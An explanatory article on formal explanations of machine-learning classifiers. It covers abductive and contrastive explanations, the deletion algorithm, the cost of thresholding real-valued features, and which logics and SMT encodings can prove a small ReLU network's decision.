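# Formal explanations of AI decisions: logics for real numbers and several valid justifications for one output

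## What a formal explanation of a decision is

A formal explanation of a machine-learning model's decision is a condition on the input that provably guarantees the decision. Suppose a bank's model declines a loan application. "Income below 20,000 and two missed payments" formally explains the refusal only if the model declines every possible application with those two properties, whatever else it contains. "Formal" refers to the proof. Researchers write the model as mathematical constraints, and a program either proves that no exception exists or finds one.

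Formal explainability, also called logic-based explainability, is part of explainable AI (XAI), the effort to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces XAI back to at least the late 1970s. Formal work on learned models began only around 2018, when two research groups started on it independently. Most of this work concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes.

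### Classifiers, conditions and entailment

A classifier takes a fixed list of input variables, called features, such as a person's age or the brightness of one pixel. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it may take, such as yes and no, or every real number from 0 to 4. The feature space F is the set of all combinations of these values. The classifier is a function κ (kappa) that assigns one class to each point of F. Darwiche's *Logic for Explainable AI* bases its whole theory on this function, regardless of how the classifier computes it, so a model that computes probabilities and a model that follows a flow chart need the same explanations if they classify every input alike. An instance is a complete input v together with its class c = κ(v).

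The running example is a small neural network from Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each with the domain [0, 4], and two hidden units that feed one score:

- h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3)
- h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)
- o = h1 − 4h2

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network assigns class c1 if o ≥ 0 and class c2 if not. (The original has two output scores, but each is the negative of the other, so one is enough.) The instance to explain is (1, 1, 3). For this instance, h1 = 2 + 3 = 5 and h2 = ReLU(−3) = 0, so o = 5 and the class is c1.

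Condition A entails condition B when every input that satisfies A also satisfies B. Logicians then call A stronger than B. For example, "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3" entails "x1 = 1", the weaker condition, which more inputs satisfy. A formal explanation of the decision on (1, 1, 3) is a condition that (1, 1, 3) satisfies and that entails "the class is c1".

That requirement alone is too easy to meet. The full description of the instance, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 and x3 = 3, entails c1 but covers only a single point. At the other extreme, "the input belongs to c1" also entails c1. Darwiche points out that this is the weakest condition that does so, but it is worthless as an explanation because it would be the same for every c1 decision. Useful explanations lie between these extremes, and finding them requires first deciding what form a condition may have.

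The best-known explanation methods offer no proof, because they treat the model as a black box and learn about it by sampling. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. SHAP gives each feature a score that approximates its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of one player's contribution to a joint outcome. Anchors searches for a short rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, the target precision was about 95 per cent. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, describe a case where a bank grants one of two friends a loan and refuses the other, but gives both the same explanation, an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50,000 and 70,000. Two instances with different classes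 can never share a formal explanation. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) checked LIME and Anchors on five datasets and found that on four of them most explanations listed too little to guarantee the prediction; on two, the share for Anchors passed 99 per cent. This is a severe test, since a single exception anywhere in the feature space counts as failure, even at an input that no applicant would ever submit. The figures establish that the rules are not guarantees, but do not measure how often they would mislead someone in practice.

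### Abductive and contrastive explanations

The simplest formal explanations fix some features at the instance's own values and leave the others free. A set X of features suffices for the decision when

- for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in X, then κ(x) = c.

Because the set of all features always suffices, an abductive explanation must also be subset-minimal. It is a set X of features that suffices and has no proper subset that suffices. If we remove any feature from X, some input agrees with the instance on the remaining features of X but falls into another class. Marques-Silva calls a set that suffices but may contain superfluous features a weak abductive explanation.

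Explanations can include superfluous features even when people regard the model as transparent. A decision tree classifies an input by a chain of tests, and this chain is the obvious explanation of the output. Marques-Silva describes a tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which one chain tests five features, although the values of just two of them guarantee the class. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that in trees from state-of-the-art learning programs, often more than 80 per cent of the paths include such superfluous features.

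Subset-minimal does not mean smallest. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, have a toy model of university admissions with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam passed, good grades. The model admits a student when it computes a probability of at least 0.5. For a student with "yes" on all four, there are three abductive explanations:

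- work experience and good grades;
- work experience, first application and exam;
- first application, exam and good grades.

The longer sets are irreducible, like the pair. For example, in the set of work experience, first application and exam, the probability can fall to 0.26 if the exam is removed, 0.12 if the first application is removed, and 0.006 if work experience is removed. Only the pair is minimum-size (or cardinality-minimal), meaning that no sufficient set has fewer features.

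Researchers mostly do not insist on the smallest set, because finding it can take far more computation. Finding a subset-minimal set takes a number of checks proportional to the number of features. Finding a minimum-size set can take exponentially many, and the problem is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, measured the difference on twelve datasets, using neural networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units and allowing half an hour per dataset. The search for minimum-size explanations ran out of time on three datasets. Where it finished, it shortened the explanations only a little. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, the average explanation shrank from 11.4 features to 9.4, while the average time rose from 0.06 seconds to 2.9.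 For most purposes the shorter explanation is not worth the extra time, though it might be for someone who must read it aloud to a patient.

Abductive explanations answer the question why the model chose this class. People often want to know something else, namely what would have had to be different. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) studies the two questions together and answers "Why not?" with contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a subset-minimal set Y of features for which

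- there is an x in F such that xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A set of features Y is a contrastive explanation if changing features in Y while the rest stay fixed can change the decision. One suitable input is enough to show this, whereas an abductive explanation is a claim about all inputs. For the admitted student, losing work experience alone leaves a probability of 0.61 and losing good grades alone leaves 0.56, so neither loss changes the decision by itself. Losing both lowers the probability to 0.006, so work experience and good grades together are a contrastive explanation. In this case, the same pair is also an abductive explanation.

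The definition accepts a change to any other class. That may be too loose when there are more than two classes, since a patient may want to know why the diagnosis was influenza rather than pneumonia in particular. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note that one can name the alternative class in the formula. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) treat "Why P but not Q?" as a separate problem in *Why this and not that?*. They compute causes for both outcomes and compare them, and show that their framework captures a minimum-size version of the contrastive explanations above.

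### Prime implicants and abduction

The two founding groups arrived at the same kind of explanation from different parts of logic. Adnan Darwiche's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, started from prime implicants. In logic with true-or-false variables, an implicant of a formula is a conjunction of simple statements ("W is true", "E is false") that entails the formula. It is prime if it no longer entails the formula when any one of the statements is removed. Shih and colleagues applied this to Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the features. They first compile the classifier into a decision diagram, a flow chart that gives the same class as the classifier on every input. They then extract the prime implicants that agree with the instance, which they named PI-explanations. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*,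 renamed them sufficient reasons.

Once the diagram exists, many further questions about the classifier take little computation to answer, but building the diagram can be hard. Shih and colleagues needed a diagram of only 630 nodes for a classifier that guesses a US congressman's party from 16 votes. However, they also proved that compilation is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, the simplest of the family, and their bounds on the size of the diagram grow exponentially with the number of features.

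Ignatiev, Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva started instead from abduction, the inference from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. Given a background theory T and an observation O, the task is to find a hypothesis that is consistent with T and, together with T, entails O. Consistency is required because a contradiction entails everything. For a classifier, T is the model written as constraints, O is the class, and the available hypotheses are the statements "feature i has the value vᵢ". These hypotheses cannot contradict T, because the instance itself satisfies them all. The model does not need to be compiled. A solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of constraints, answers each question as it comes up, and the method applies to any model that can be encoded for such a solver. They call the result an abductive explanation, often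 shortened to AXp, and use CXp for the contrastive kind.

In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) regards the two perspectives as equivalent but prefers abduction because it extends more easily to features with many values and to models with numerical outputs. "PI-explanation", "sufficient reason" and "abductive explanation" therefore mean the same thing, at least when the explanation consists of fixed feature values.

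Early comparisons between the camps need care. For one congressman's voting record, the shortest explanations that Shih and colleagues found had nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and explained the same record with three to five votes, a result they call impressive. But the classifiers were different. A network whose output depends on only a few votes will have short explanations under any method, so the comparison provides hardly any evidence about the explanation methods themselves.

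### The deletion algorithm

A single pass over the features finds one abductive explanation. The procedure starts with every feature fixed at its value in the instance. It frees each feature in turn and checks whether the features still fixed guarantee the decision. If they don't, it fixes the feature again; otherwise the feature stays free for the rest of the pass. In each check, a solver looks for an input that matches the fixed features and belongs to another class. The decision is guaranteed exactly when no such input exists. The features still fixed at the end of the pass are an abductive explanation.

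One pass through the features is enough, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. An insufficient set therefore has no sufficient subset, so a removal that failed while more features were fixed will fail again with fewer. For the same reason, a test of minimality need only try removing features one at a time. With 20 features that means at most 20 checks, whereas a search through all subsets would have over a million candidates. The procedure is much older than its use here. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace it to 1991 work on over-constrained problems and to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984, and they mention others who find it implicit in John Stuart Mill's work of 1843.

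The running example is small enough to check by hand. Raising x1 or x3 can only raise the score o, while raising x2 can only lower it or leave it unchanged. For any set of free features, o is therefore lowest when each free feature takes its least favourable value, which is 0 for x1 and x3 and 4 for x2. If o is at least 0 at those values, it is at least 0 for every other choice of the free features.

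We first test x2, keeping x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 fixed. The worst case is the input (1, 4, 3), where −x1 + x2 − x3 is 0, so h2 = 0 and o is still 5. The decision does not change, so x2 stays free.

The algorithm next frees x1, leaving only x3 = 3 fixed. The hardest input is then (0, 4, 3), where h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, which gives o = 3 − 4 = −1 and class c2. The algorithm therefore fixes x1 again. Last, it frees x3, leaving only x1 = 1 fixed. At (1, 4, 0), h1 = 2 and h2 = 3, which gives o = 2 − 12 = −10 and again class c2, so x3 must stay fixed too. The algorithm returns {x1, x3}, so whenever x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, the class is c1 for every value of x2 between 0 and 4.

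The proof covers only the domains that someone has specified. If the domain of x2 had run up to 6, the first test would have failed, because the score at (1, 6, 3) is 5 − 8 = −3. Kolárik and colleagues argue that domains should be finite because a network learns from a finite range of data and behaves unpredictably far outside it. That is sensible, but a person still has to choose the bounds, and the explanation depends on that choice.

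A failed check can also yield an explanation. The input (0, 4, 3) differs from the instance only in x1 and x2, so changing both can alter the decision. Changing x2 alone cannot, as the first test showed, and changing x1 alone cannot because the unit h2 stays at 0 for every x1 when x2 = 1 and x3 = 3. The set {x1, x2} is therefore a contrastive explanation of the same decision.

The order in which features are tested determines which explanation the algorithm produces. Ignatiev and colleagues found this with small neural networks trained to tell one handwritten digit from another, using the 784 pixels of each image as features. When they tested the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanation consisted of pixels in the bottom part of the image. It was logically correct, but they concede that it gave no reasonable hint of why the image counts as a one or a three. Testing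 the pixels far from the centre first produced different, equally valid explanations for the same images. On average, each explanation took about 53 seconds to compute and kept 64 per cent of the pixels. In 2022 Marques-Silva still counted neural networks among the models for which such algorithms were not efficient at large scale.

In the running example, {x1, x3} is a correct explanation with no unnecessary inputs. However, it applies only where x1 is exactly 1 and x3 is exactly 3, and the network also assigns c1 when x1 is 1.01. When inputs are real numbers, a list of fixed values can therefore leave out other values that lead to the same decision. {x1, x2} and {x2, x3} are also abductive explanations of this decision, so someone who asks for a reason could receive any of the three with equal justification, and it is unclear what that person should do.

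## What true-or-false explanations lose when features are real numbers

Abductive explanations are written in propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements such as "x1 = 1" using "and", "or" and "not", and has no way to represent quantities. It suits yes-or-no features such as "entrance exam passed". It has several shortcomings when features are real numbers, and better thresholds for turning those numbers into true-or-false statements can fix only some of them.

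### Fixed values cover no volume

The domain of the running example is a cube with sides of length 4. The explanation {x1, x3} fixes x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, so the inputs that satisfy it form a line segment parallel to the x2 axis. The other two abductive explanations, {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, also correspond to line segments, and all three segments cross at the instance (1, 1, 3). A line segment has no volume, so each explanation's coverage, the share of inputs that satisfy it, is zero by volume, although more than nine-tenths of the cube belongs to c1.

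In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict heart attack risk from 13 patient features. Abductive explanations of its decisions freed 38 per cent of the features on average, so about eight stayed fixed at one patient's exact values. Such an explanation covers zero volume but can still apply to another patient. Doctors record ages in whole years, for instance, so two patients can easily share one, but they will rarely share eight values at once. In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) contrast a statement about patients who are 180 cm tall and 56 years old with one about patients between 175 and 185 cm tall and between 50 and 60 years old. Some algorithms widen fixed values into such ranges while proving that the decision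 still holds.

### Thresholds and the rules that link them

Propositional logic can express ranges of numbers after a step called discretisation. This step replaces each numeric feature with yes-or-no features such as "x ≤ 3", one for each chosen threshold.

To a propositional solver, "x ≤ 3" and "x ≤ 5" are unrelated symbols. Its search includes the case where the first is true and the second false, which no number satisfies, unless the encoding has a rule that the first implies the second. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues add such rules for conditions like "income above 1000" and "income above 2000" in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees*. With n thresholds on one feature there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, but only n + 1 of them describe a possible number. A rule for each pair of neighbouring thresholds excludes the impossible combinations. Without these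 rules, the solver might reject a valid short explanation because of an impossible applicant who earns more than 2000 and less than 1000, and return a longer one. It would still never accept a false explanation, because impossible inputs can only add counterexamples.

The choice of thresholds has worse consequences. Suppose inputs to the running example are spread evenly over the cube, so the median of each feature is 2, and we cut each feature there. This divides the cube into eight smaller ones. The instance (1, 1, 3) lies in the one with x1 ≤ 2, x2 ≤ 2 and x3 > 2, where every input belongs to c1. The condition "x2 ≤ 2 and x3 > 2" is enough to guarantee c1, and it covers a quarter of the domain, a much larger region than a line.

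If only the cut for x3 moves, from 2 to 1, the instance (1, 1, 3) has the same yes-or-no answers as the input (0, 2, 1.1), which scores 1.1 − 4 × 0.9 = −2.5 and so belongs to class c2. No combination of the available statements separates the two inputs, so the decision on (1, 1, 3) has no formal explanation in this vocabulary. Even with every cut at 2, four of the eight small cubes contain inputs of both classes, so half of all inputs have no explanation.

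### The exact region of the running example

The network is small enough for us to work out exactly which inputs belong to c1. Since x1 and x3 are never negative, h1 is always 2x1 + x3. The other hidden unit gives two cases:

- If x2 ≤ x1 + x3, then h2 = 0 and o = 2x1 + x3, which is at least 0, so the class is c1.
- If x2 > x1 + x3, then o = 2x1 + x3 − 4(−x1 + x2 − x3) = 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3, and the class is c1 exactly when this is at least 0.

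In the first case, 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 is at least 0 too, because 4x2 is at most 4x1 + 4x3, which leaves at least 2x1 + x3. One inequality therefore describes the class on the whole domain:

- the class is c1 exactly when 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0.

This region's volume is easier to find by measuring c2 first. For a given x2, the inputs in c2 are those with 6x1 + 5x3 < 4x2. They form a triangle with legs 2x2/3 and 4x2/5 and area 4x2²/15. Integrating from x2 = 0 to x2 = 4 gives 256/45, out of a total volume of 64. So c2 takes up 4/45 of the domain and c1 the remaining 41/45, or 91.1 per cent.

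In the inequality, a rise of either 2/3 in x1 or 4/5 in x3 offsets a rise of 1 in x2. Threshold conditions on single features cannot express this trade-off, because any formula built from finitely many of them describes a finite union of boxes, and the region of c1 is not such a union.

No finite union of boxes matches c1 exactly, and the slice of the cube at x2 = 4 is enough to prove it. In that slice, c1 is the area where 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16, and its boundary is a slanted line from x1 = 8/3 on one axis to x3 = 16/5 on the other. A finite union of boxes that matched c1 in the whole cube would give finitely many rectangles, with sides parallel to the axes, that cover exactly this area. Every point of the line belongs to c1, so each would have to lie in some rectangle. But a rectangle that contains two points of the line also contains the point that combines the smaller x1 of the two with the smaller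 x3, and that point lies below the line, in c2. So each rectangle contains at most one point of the line, and finitely many rectangles cannot cover infinitely many points.

Boxes can still approximate the region, but a closer approximation needs more conditions. In the same slice, "x1 ≥ 8/3 or x3 ≥ 16/5" guarantees c1 with two conditions, but it leaves out c1 inputs that make up 26.7 per cent of the slice. Adding "or (x1 ≥ 4/3 and x3 ≥ 8/5)" doubles the conditions to four and halves the omitted share to 13.3 per cent. A staircase of boxes with n equal steps needs 2n conditions and leaves out 4/(15n) of the slice. Reducing the omitted share below 1 per cent takes 27 steps and 54 conditions, whereas the inequality is exact. In the full cube the boundary is a plane, so the staircase has to descend in two directions, and the number of boxes grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

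Trained networks also have boundaries of this sort. Labbaf and colleagues found that the heart attack network's predicted risk depends partly on a relation between age and cholesterol. Explanations that give each feature a separate range cannot express such relations, so a logic that includes arithmetic is needed.

### Why decision trees lose nothing

The boundary is slanted because the network adds weighted features. Each test in an ordinary decision tree instead compares one feature with one threshold, and a finite tree has finitely many thresholds.

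Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, use this to make numeric features discrete. If a tree tests a feature against n thresholds, they replace its numeric values with the n + 1 intervals those thresholds create. One tree for identifying iris species tests petal width against 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7 and petal length against only 4.9, which gives four intervals for width and two for length. A flower with width 0.8 and length 5.3 becomes "width above 0.6 and at most 1.5, length above 4.9". The discrete tree classifies every flower as the original does, because two values in the same interval give the same result on every test. The same method works for an ensemble, a model that combines the outputs of many trees, using the thresholds from all the trees. Audemard and colleagues computed explanations for ensembles with up to 800 conditions, mostly within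 a few seconds.

For a single tree, an explanation hardly needs a solver. Darwiche and Hirth had introduced the complete reason for a decision, a formula whose prime implicants are exactly the abductive explanations. Darwiche and Ji give a closed form for it, meaning a fixed recipe that builds the formula in one pass over the tree:

- A leaf with the instance's class becomes "true", and a leaf with any other class becomes "false".
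- At a node that tests feature X, each branch contributes the formula of the subtree below it. If the instance's value of X leads down a different branch, the recipe adds "or X has the instance's value". It then joins the contributions of all the branches with "and".

Each branch the instance does not take must either lead to the same class or be unreachable because of the instance's own value.

The recipe can be applied to a tree that imitates the running example. With every cut at 2, the most accurate imitation assigns c1 if x2 ≤ 2, x1 > 2 or x3 > 2, and otherwise c2. The tree tests x2 first, then x1, then x3. For the instance (1, 1, 3), the branch x2 ≤ 2 ends in c1 and contributes "true". The instance cannot enter the branch x2 > 2 as long as x2 ≤ 2. Below that branch, x1 > 2 leads to c1, and x1 ≤ 2 leads to the test of x3, where "x3 > 2" prevents the instance from reaching the only c2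 leaf. The complete reason is therefore "x2 ≤ 2 or x3 > 2". It gives two abductive explanations, each with a single condition, and one contrastive explanation, which consists of x2 and x3 together.

Both abductive explanations are exact for the tree but false for the network. The input (0, 2, 0) satisfies "x2 ≤ 2" and (0, 4, 3) satisfies "x3 > 2", but the network assigns both to c2. Proving an explanation for a model that imitates the network therefore doesn't guarantee that it holds for the network itself. The tree disagrees with the network on 7.0 per cent of the cube, only slightly better than the 8.9 per cent for a model that always outputs c1.

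### General reasons

Even when discretisation is exact, the explanations can be needlessly narrow. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a tree that tests age against 18 and 40 and body mass index (BMI) against 25, 27 and 30. For a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the decision is yes. After discretisation, the only abductive explanation is the patient's full description: age at least 40, and BMI at least 27 but below 30. The upper limit of 30 is there only because the tree uses that threshold somewhere, and the decision would be the same at a BMI of 32. In an ensemble with hundreds of thresholds, the intervals would be far narrower, and the explanation would again be close to a list of fixed values.

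Their remedy is to let an explanation list a set of values for each feature. A general sufficient reason is a conjunction of such conditions that is true of the instance and guarantees the decision. It must be as weak as possible, and no other conjunction that meets these requirements may use only some of its features. The patient has two:

- age at least 18 and BMI at least 27;
- age at least 40 and BMI at least 25.

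The allowed values need not form a range. In another of their examples, a classifier judges Susan susceptible to a disease. She is over 55 and overweight and has blood type A. One abductive explanation is "55 or older, blood type A", and the general version is "55 or older, blood type A or B". A second classifier makes the same decision and has the same abductive explanations for Susan, but its general version has "A or O", a difference that is lost when explanations use only fixed values.

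General reasons also make contrastive explanations more reliable. From an ordinary contrastive explanation, the 42-year-old learns only that some change in BMI would alter the decision, but not which changes would work. A change to 32, for example, would not. A contrastive explanation based on general reasons includes the condition to break, BMI ≥ 25, so any BMI below 25 is certain to reverse the decision if age stays the same.

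For decision trees, the recipe for the complete reason needs one change to produce a formula from which these explanations follow. Where the original adds "or X has the instance's value", the new version adds "or X has any value that does not lead down this branch". The result is more informative, but there may be more explanations to choose from, because two general reasons can list the same features, as the patient's two do, while two fixed-value explanations of one decision cannot. The patient's two reasons form a small staircase, in which a lower BMI is enough at a higher age. A finite number of such steps can describe the region exactly for a tree, but not for the running example.

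### What median cuts cost on real data

The loss on real data depends on how much relevant information remains when we know only which side of a threshold a value falls on. In *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2023) tested a very coarse scheme that splits each numeric feature once, at its median. They searched for short formulas that predict a yes-or-no label in the data, not ones that explain an existing model, so their results measure lost accuracy and come with no guarantee about any classifier.

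Half of each dataset was used for training and half for testing. For each maximum length, a solver found the formula with the fewest training errors, where length counts every feature and every "and", "or" and "not". Longer formulas kept improving on the training half, but beyond some length they stopped improving on the test half, and the search ended there. For the credit data, this gave a formula of length 6. It grants the loan to anyone with a management-level job, and to everyone else unless they have a negative balance and want a loan of more than median duration.

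| Data | Instances | Formula length | Test error | Lowest cited error of another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1000 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.24 (neural network) |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 8 | 0.047 | 0.026 (naive Bayes) |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 351 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.04 (neural network) |

These comparisons are rough because the other errors come from separate studies, and because Jaakkola and colleagues chose the formula lengths by looking at the test errors, which makes the formulas look somewhat more accurate than they are. The breast cancer error is nearly double the best cited one, but the difference is only about seven cases in a test half of about 341 tumours. On the radar data, the formula makes more than three times as many errors as the neural network.

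The likely reason is the kind of features in each dataset. Many of the credit features are categories, which turn into yes-or-no statements without loss, and only one of the three conditions in the credit formula involves a median. The breast cancer features are graded scores for which high values tend to indicate malignancy, so "above the median" keeps much of the relevant information. The radar features are real-valued signal readings, and a median cut keeps only which half a reading falls in. Jaakkola and colleagues expected larger errors on the radar data for this reason. However, their experiment does not isolate the cause, because the neural network could also combine many readings with weights, which a formula of length 7 could not do even with perfect thresholds.

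Two later papers from the same group bear on whether better thresholds would help. In *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) still cut each numeric feature at its median, but selected up to ten features and computed the best possible formula over them. On most of the 12 datasets, the resulting formulas came close to random forests and XGBoost, two standard kinds of tree ensemble. The largest gaps were on Covertype and Electricity, two benchmarks that their creators had picked for not being too easy. The group expected more careful discretisation to improve the method significantly on many datasets.

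In *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) then let the solver choose the thresholds during the search, using either one cut or an interval per feature. They compared the results with median cuts on seven datasets, this time measuring accuracy on data not used to choose the formula. The formulas usually became shorter. On the breast cancer data, average length fell from 8.8 with medians to 6.5 with one learned cut and 5.5 with intervals. Part of the reduction may be an artefact, since the more flexible searches could hit the 72-hour time limit before reaching longer formulas.

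Freely chosen thresholds clearly improved accuracy on only one dataset, which covers university dropout. There the useful threshold for the number of course units passed in the second semester was 2, while the median was 5. On several other datasets the median formulas were as accurate or slightly better, because freely chosen thresholds can fit chance patterns in the training data. Choosing thresholds freely also made training much slower. On a diabetes dataset, the average training time rose from 19 seconds with medians to about 17 hours with one learned threshold and 53 hours with intervals.

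So the median was already good enough for most of these seven datasets. But the seven did not include the radar data, Covertype or Electricity, where median cuts had done worst. The earlier of the two 2024 papers had already described searching all formulas up to a given length as infeasible on datasets like Covertype, which has more than 400,000 rows. It is therefore unknown how much learned thresholds could reduce the loss on such data.

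## Logics that can state and check claims about real numbers

A formal explanation states a condition in a logic. The model must be expressed in the same logic so that a solver can decide whether any input satisfies the condition but gets a different class. A richer logic can state more conditions and describe more kinds of model, but it makes checking harder, and for some logics no algorithm can check every case.

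### What each logic can express

Propositional logic is the simplest candidate. Deciding whether a propositional formula has an assignment of true and false to its variables that satisfies it is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

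The next logic allows bounds on single variables, such as "x3 ≤ 2". Here x3 is a number, so "x3 ≤ 1" implies "x3 ≤ 2" without the linking rules that discretisation needs. The conditions still describe finite unions of boxes, and checking is still NP-complete.

Linear real arithmetic adds weighted sums, so it can state 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0, the exact region of class c1 in the running example. Linear programming takes polynomial time to find a solution to a plain list of linear inequalities or prove that none exists. Allowing "or" makes the problem harder, since the solver may have to try both alternatives, but the resulting satisfiability problem is NP-complete, like that of propositional logic.

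Polynomial arithmetic also allows variables to multiply each other. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers is true, even if it uses "for all" and "there exists". No such algorithm exists for whole numbers. For real numbers, the standard general method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. Deciding only whether a solution exists is NP-hard and can be done with a polynomial amount of memory.

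Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the theory of the real numbers with the exponential function is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. Their theorem doesn't cover the case where the conjecture is false. Adding the sine function on the whole real line makes the theory undecidable, because the zeros of sine are evenly spaced and can be used to represent the whole numbers.

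| Logic | Example of a condition | Is there a solution? | Model parts it describes exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | exam passed or good grades | NP-complete | trees after discretisation |
| Bounds on single variables | x2 ≤ 2 and x3 > 2 | NP-complete | decision trees |
| Linear real arithmetic | 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0 | NP-complete | tree ensembles, ReLU networks |
| Polynomial arithmetic | x1 · x2 ≥ 3 | NP-hard, decidable | products of activations |
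| With the exponential function | e^x1 + e^x2 ≤ 5 | decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds | sigmoid, softmax, attention |

Some logics add time instead of quantities. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines abductive and contrastive explanations for rules about sequences of events. One of its rules requires a delivery robot with a low battery to charge at the next step. If a two-step record ends with a low battery, that fact alone is an abductive explanation of the violation, because there is no later step for charging. Each event at each moment is a yes-or-no feature, so a temperature curve would first need thresholds to convert it into such features. Signal temporal logic replaces the events with inequalities on real-valued signals, but the paper's definitions do not cover it.

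### Which parts of a model need which logic

A decision tree needs only bounds on individual variables. A tree ensemble adds up the scores of its leaves, and a ReLU network adds up weighted inputs, so both need linear arithmetic. Linear arithmetic also covers convolutions, which are weighted sums over image patches, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values and so amounts to a choice between linear cases.

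Many classifiers end with softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Kolárik and colleagues leave softmax out of the encoding. It never changes which score is largest, so it doesn't affect the predicted class.

A condition on the probability itself is harder to state. With two classes, "the probability of c1 is at least 0.9" is still linear, because it holds exactly when the score of c1 exceeds the other score by at least ln 9, about 2.2. With three classes and scores o1, o2 and o3, the condition becomes e^(o2 − o1) + e^(o3 − o1) ≤ 1/9. Its boundary is curved, so no finite combination of linear inequalities can express it exactly.

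Exponentials inside the network cannot be left out. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), is common in the hidden layers of older networks. Transformers weigh parts of their input against each other using attention, which multiplies activations together and then applies softmax in the middle of the computation.

In practice, verifiers (solvers specialised in neural networks) replace such a function with an enclosure, such as two straight lines that the sigmoid curve lies between on a bounded interval. Anything a verifier proves for all values between the lines also holds for the curve. If the proof fails, the apparent counterexample may lie between the lines but off the curve, so the verifier may return "unknown". A verifier that can return "unknown" is called incomplete, while a complete one always finds either a proof or a real counterexample.

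### The running example as constraints

The running example has only ReLU units, so linear real arithmetic describes it exactly. The encoding gives each hidden unit a variable z for the weighted sum that enters it and splits the ReLU into two cases:

- z1 = 2x1 + x3, and either (z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1) or (z1 < 0 and h1 = 0)
- z2 = −x1 + x2 − x3, and either (z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2) or (z2 < 0 and h2 = 0)
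- o = h1 − 4h2
- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 4, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 4, 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 4
- o < 0

The first three lines encode the network and the fourth encodes the domain. The last line negates the class, which restricts the search to inputs outside c1. With more classes, the last line would be "some other class has a higher score", written as an "or" with one alternative for each other class.

These constraints are satisfiable on their own, for instance by (0, 4, 3), where o = −1. Adding the instance, x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 3, forces o = 5 and makes the constraints contradictory. Any weaker condition on the input that keeps the contradiction is also an explanation, and the methods that Kolárik and colleagues survey differ in how they search for such a condition.

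To test the set {x1, x3}, the solver adds only x1 = 1 and x3 = 3. Then h1 = 5 and z2 = x2 − 4, which leaves two cases:

- If z2 < 0, then h2 = 0 and o = 5, which contradicts o < 0.
- If z2 ≥ 0, then o = 5 − 4(x2 − 4) = 21 − 4x2. This is negative only if x2 > 5.25, which contradicts x2 ≤ 4.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the constraints are unsatisfiable and {x1, x3} guarantees c1. Each contradiction has a short certificate. In the second case, adding 21 − 4x2 < 0 to four times the bound x2 ≤ 4 gives 5 < 0. Anyone can check that sum without trusting the solver, and Craig interpolation builds explanations from such certificates.

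If the solver adds only x3 = 3, the case z2 ≥ 0 gives o = 6x1 − 4x2 + 15. This is negative in a small triangular corner where x2 is above 3.75 and x1 is below 1/6, so the constraints are satisfiable and x3 alone is not enough. The triangle has area 1/48 in a slice of area 16, or one part in 768. Testing 1,000 random inputs with x3 = 3 would miss it about 27 per cent of the time, leading to the wrong conclusion that x3 = 3 is enough.

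An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. The search picks a case for each ReLU, and the arithmetic procedure checks the resulting linear inequalities.

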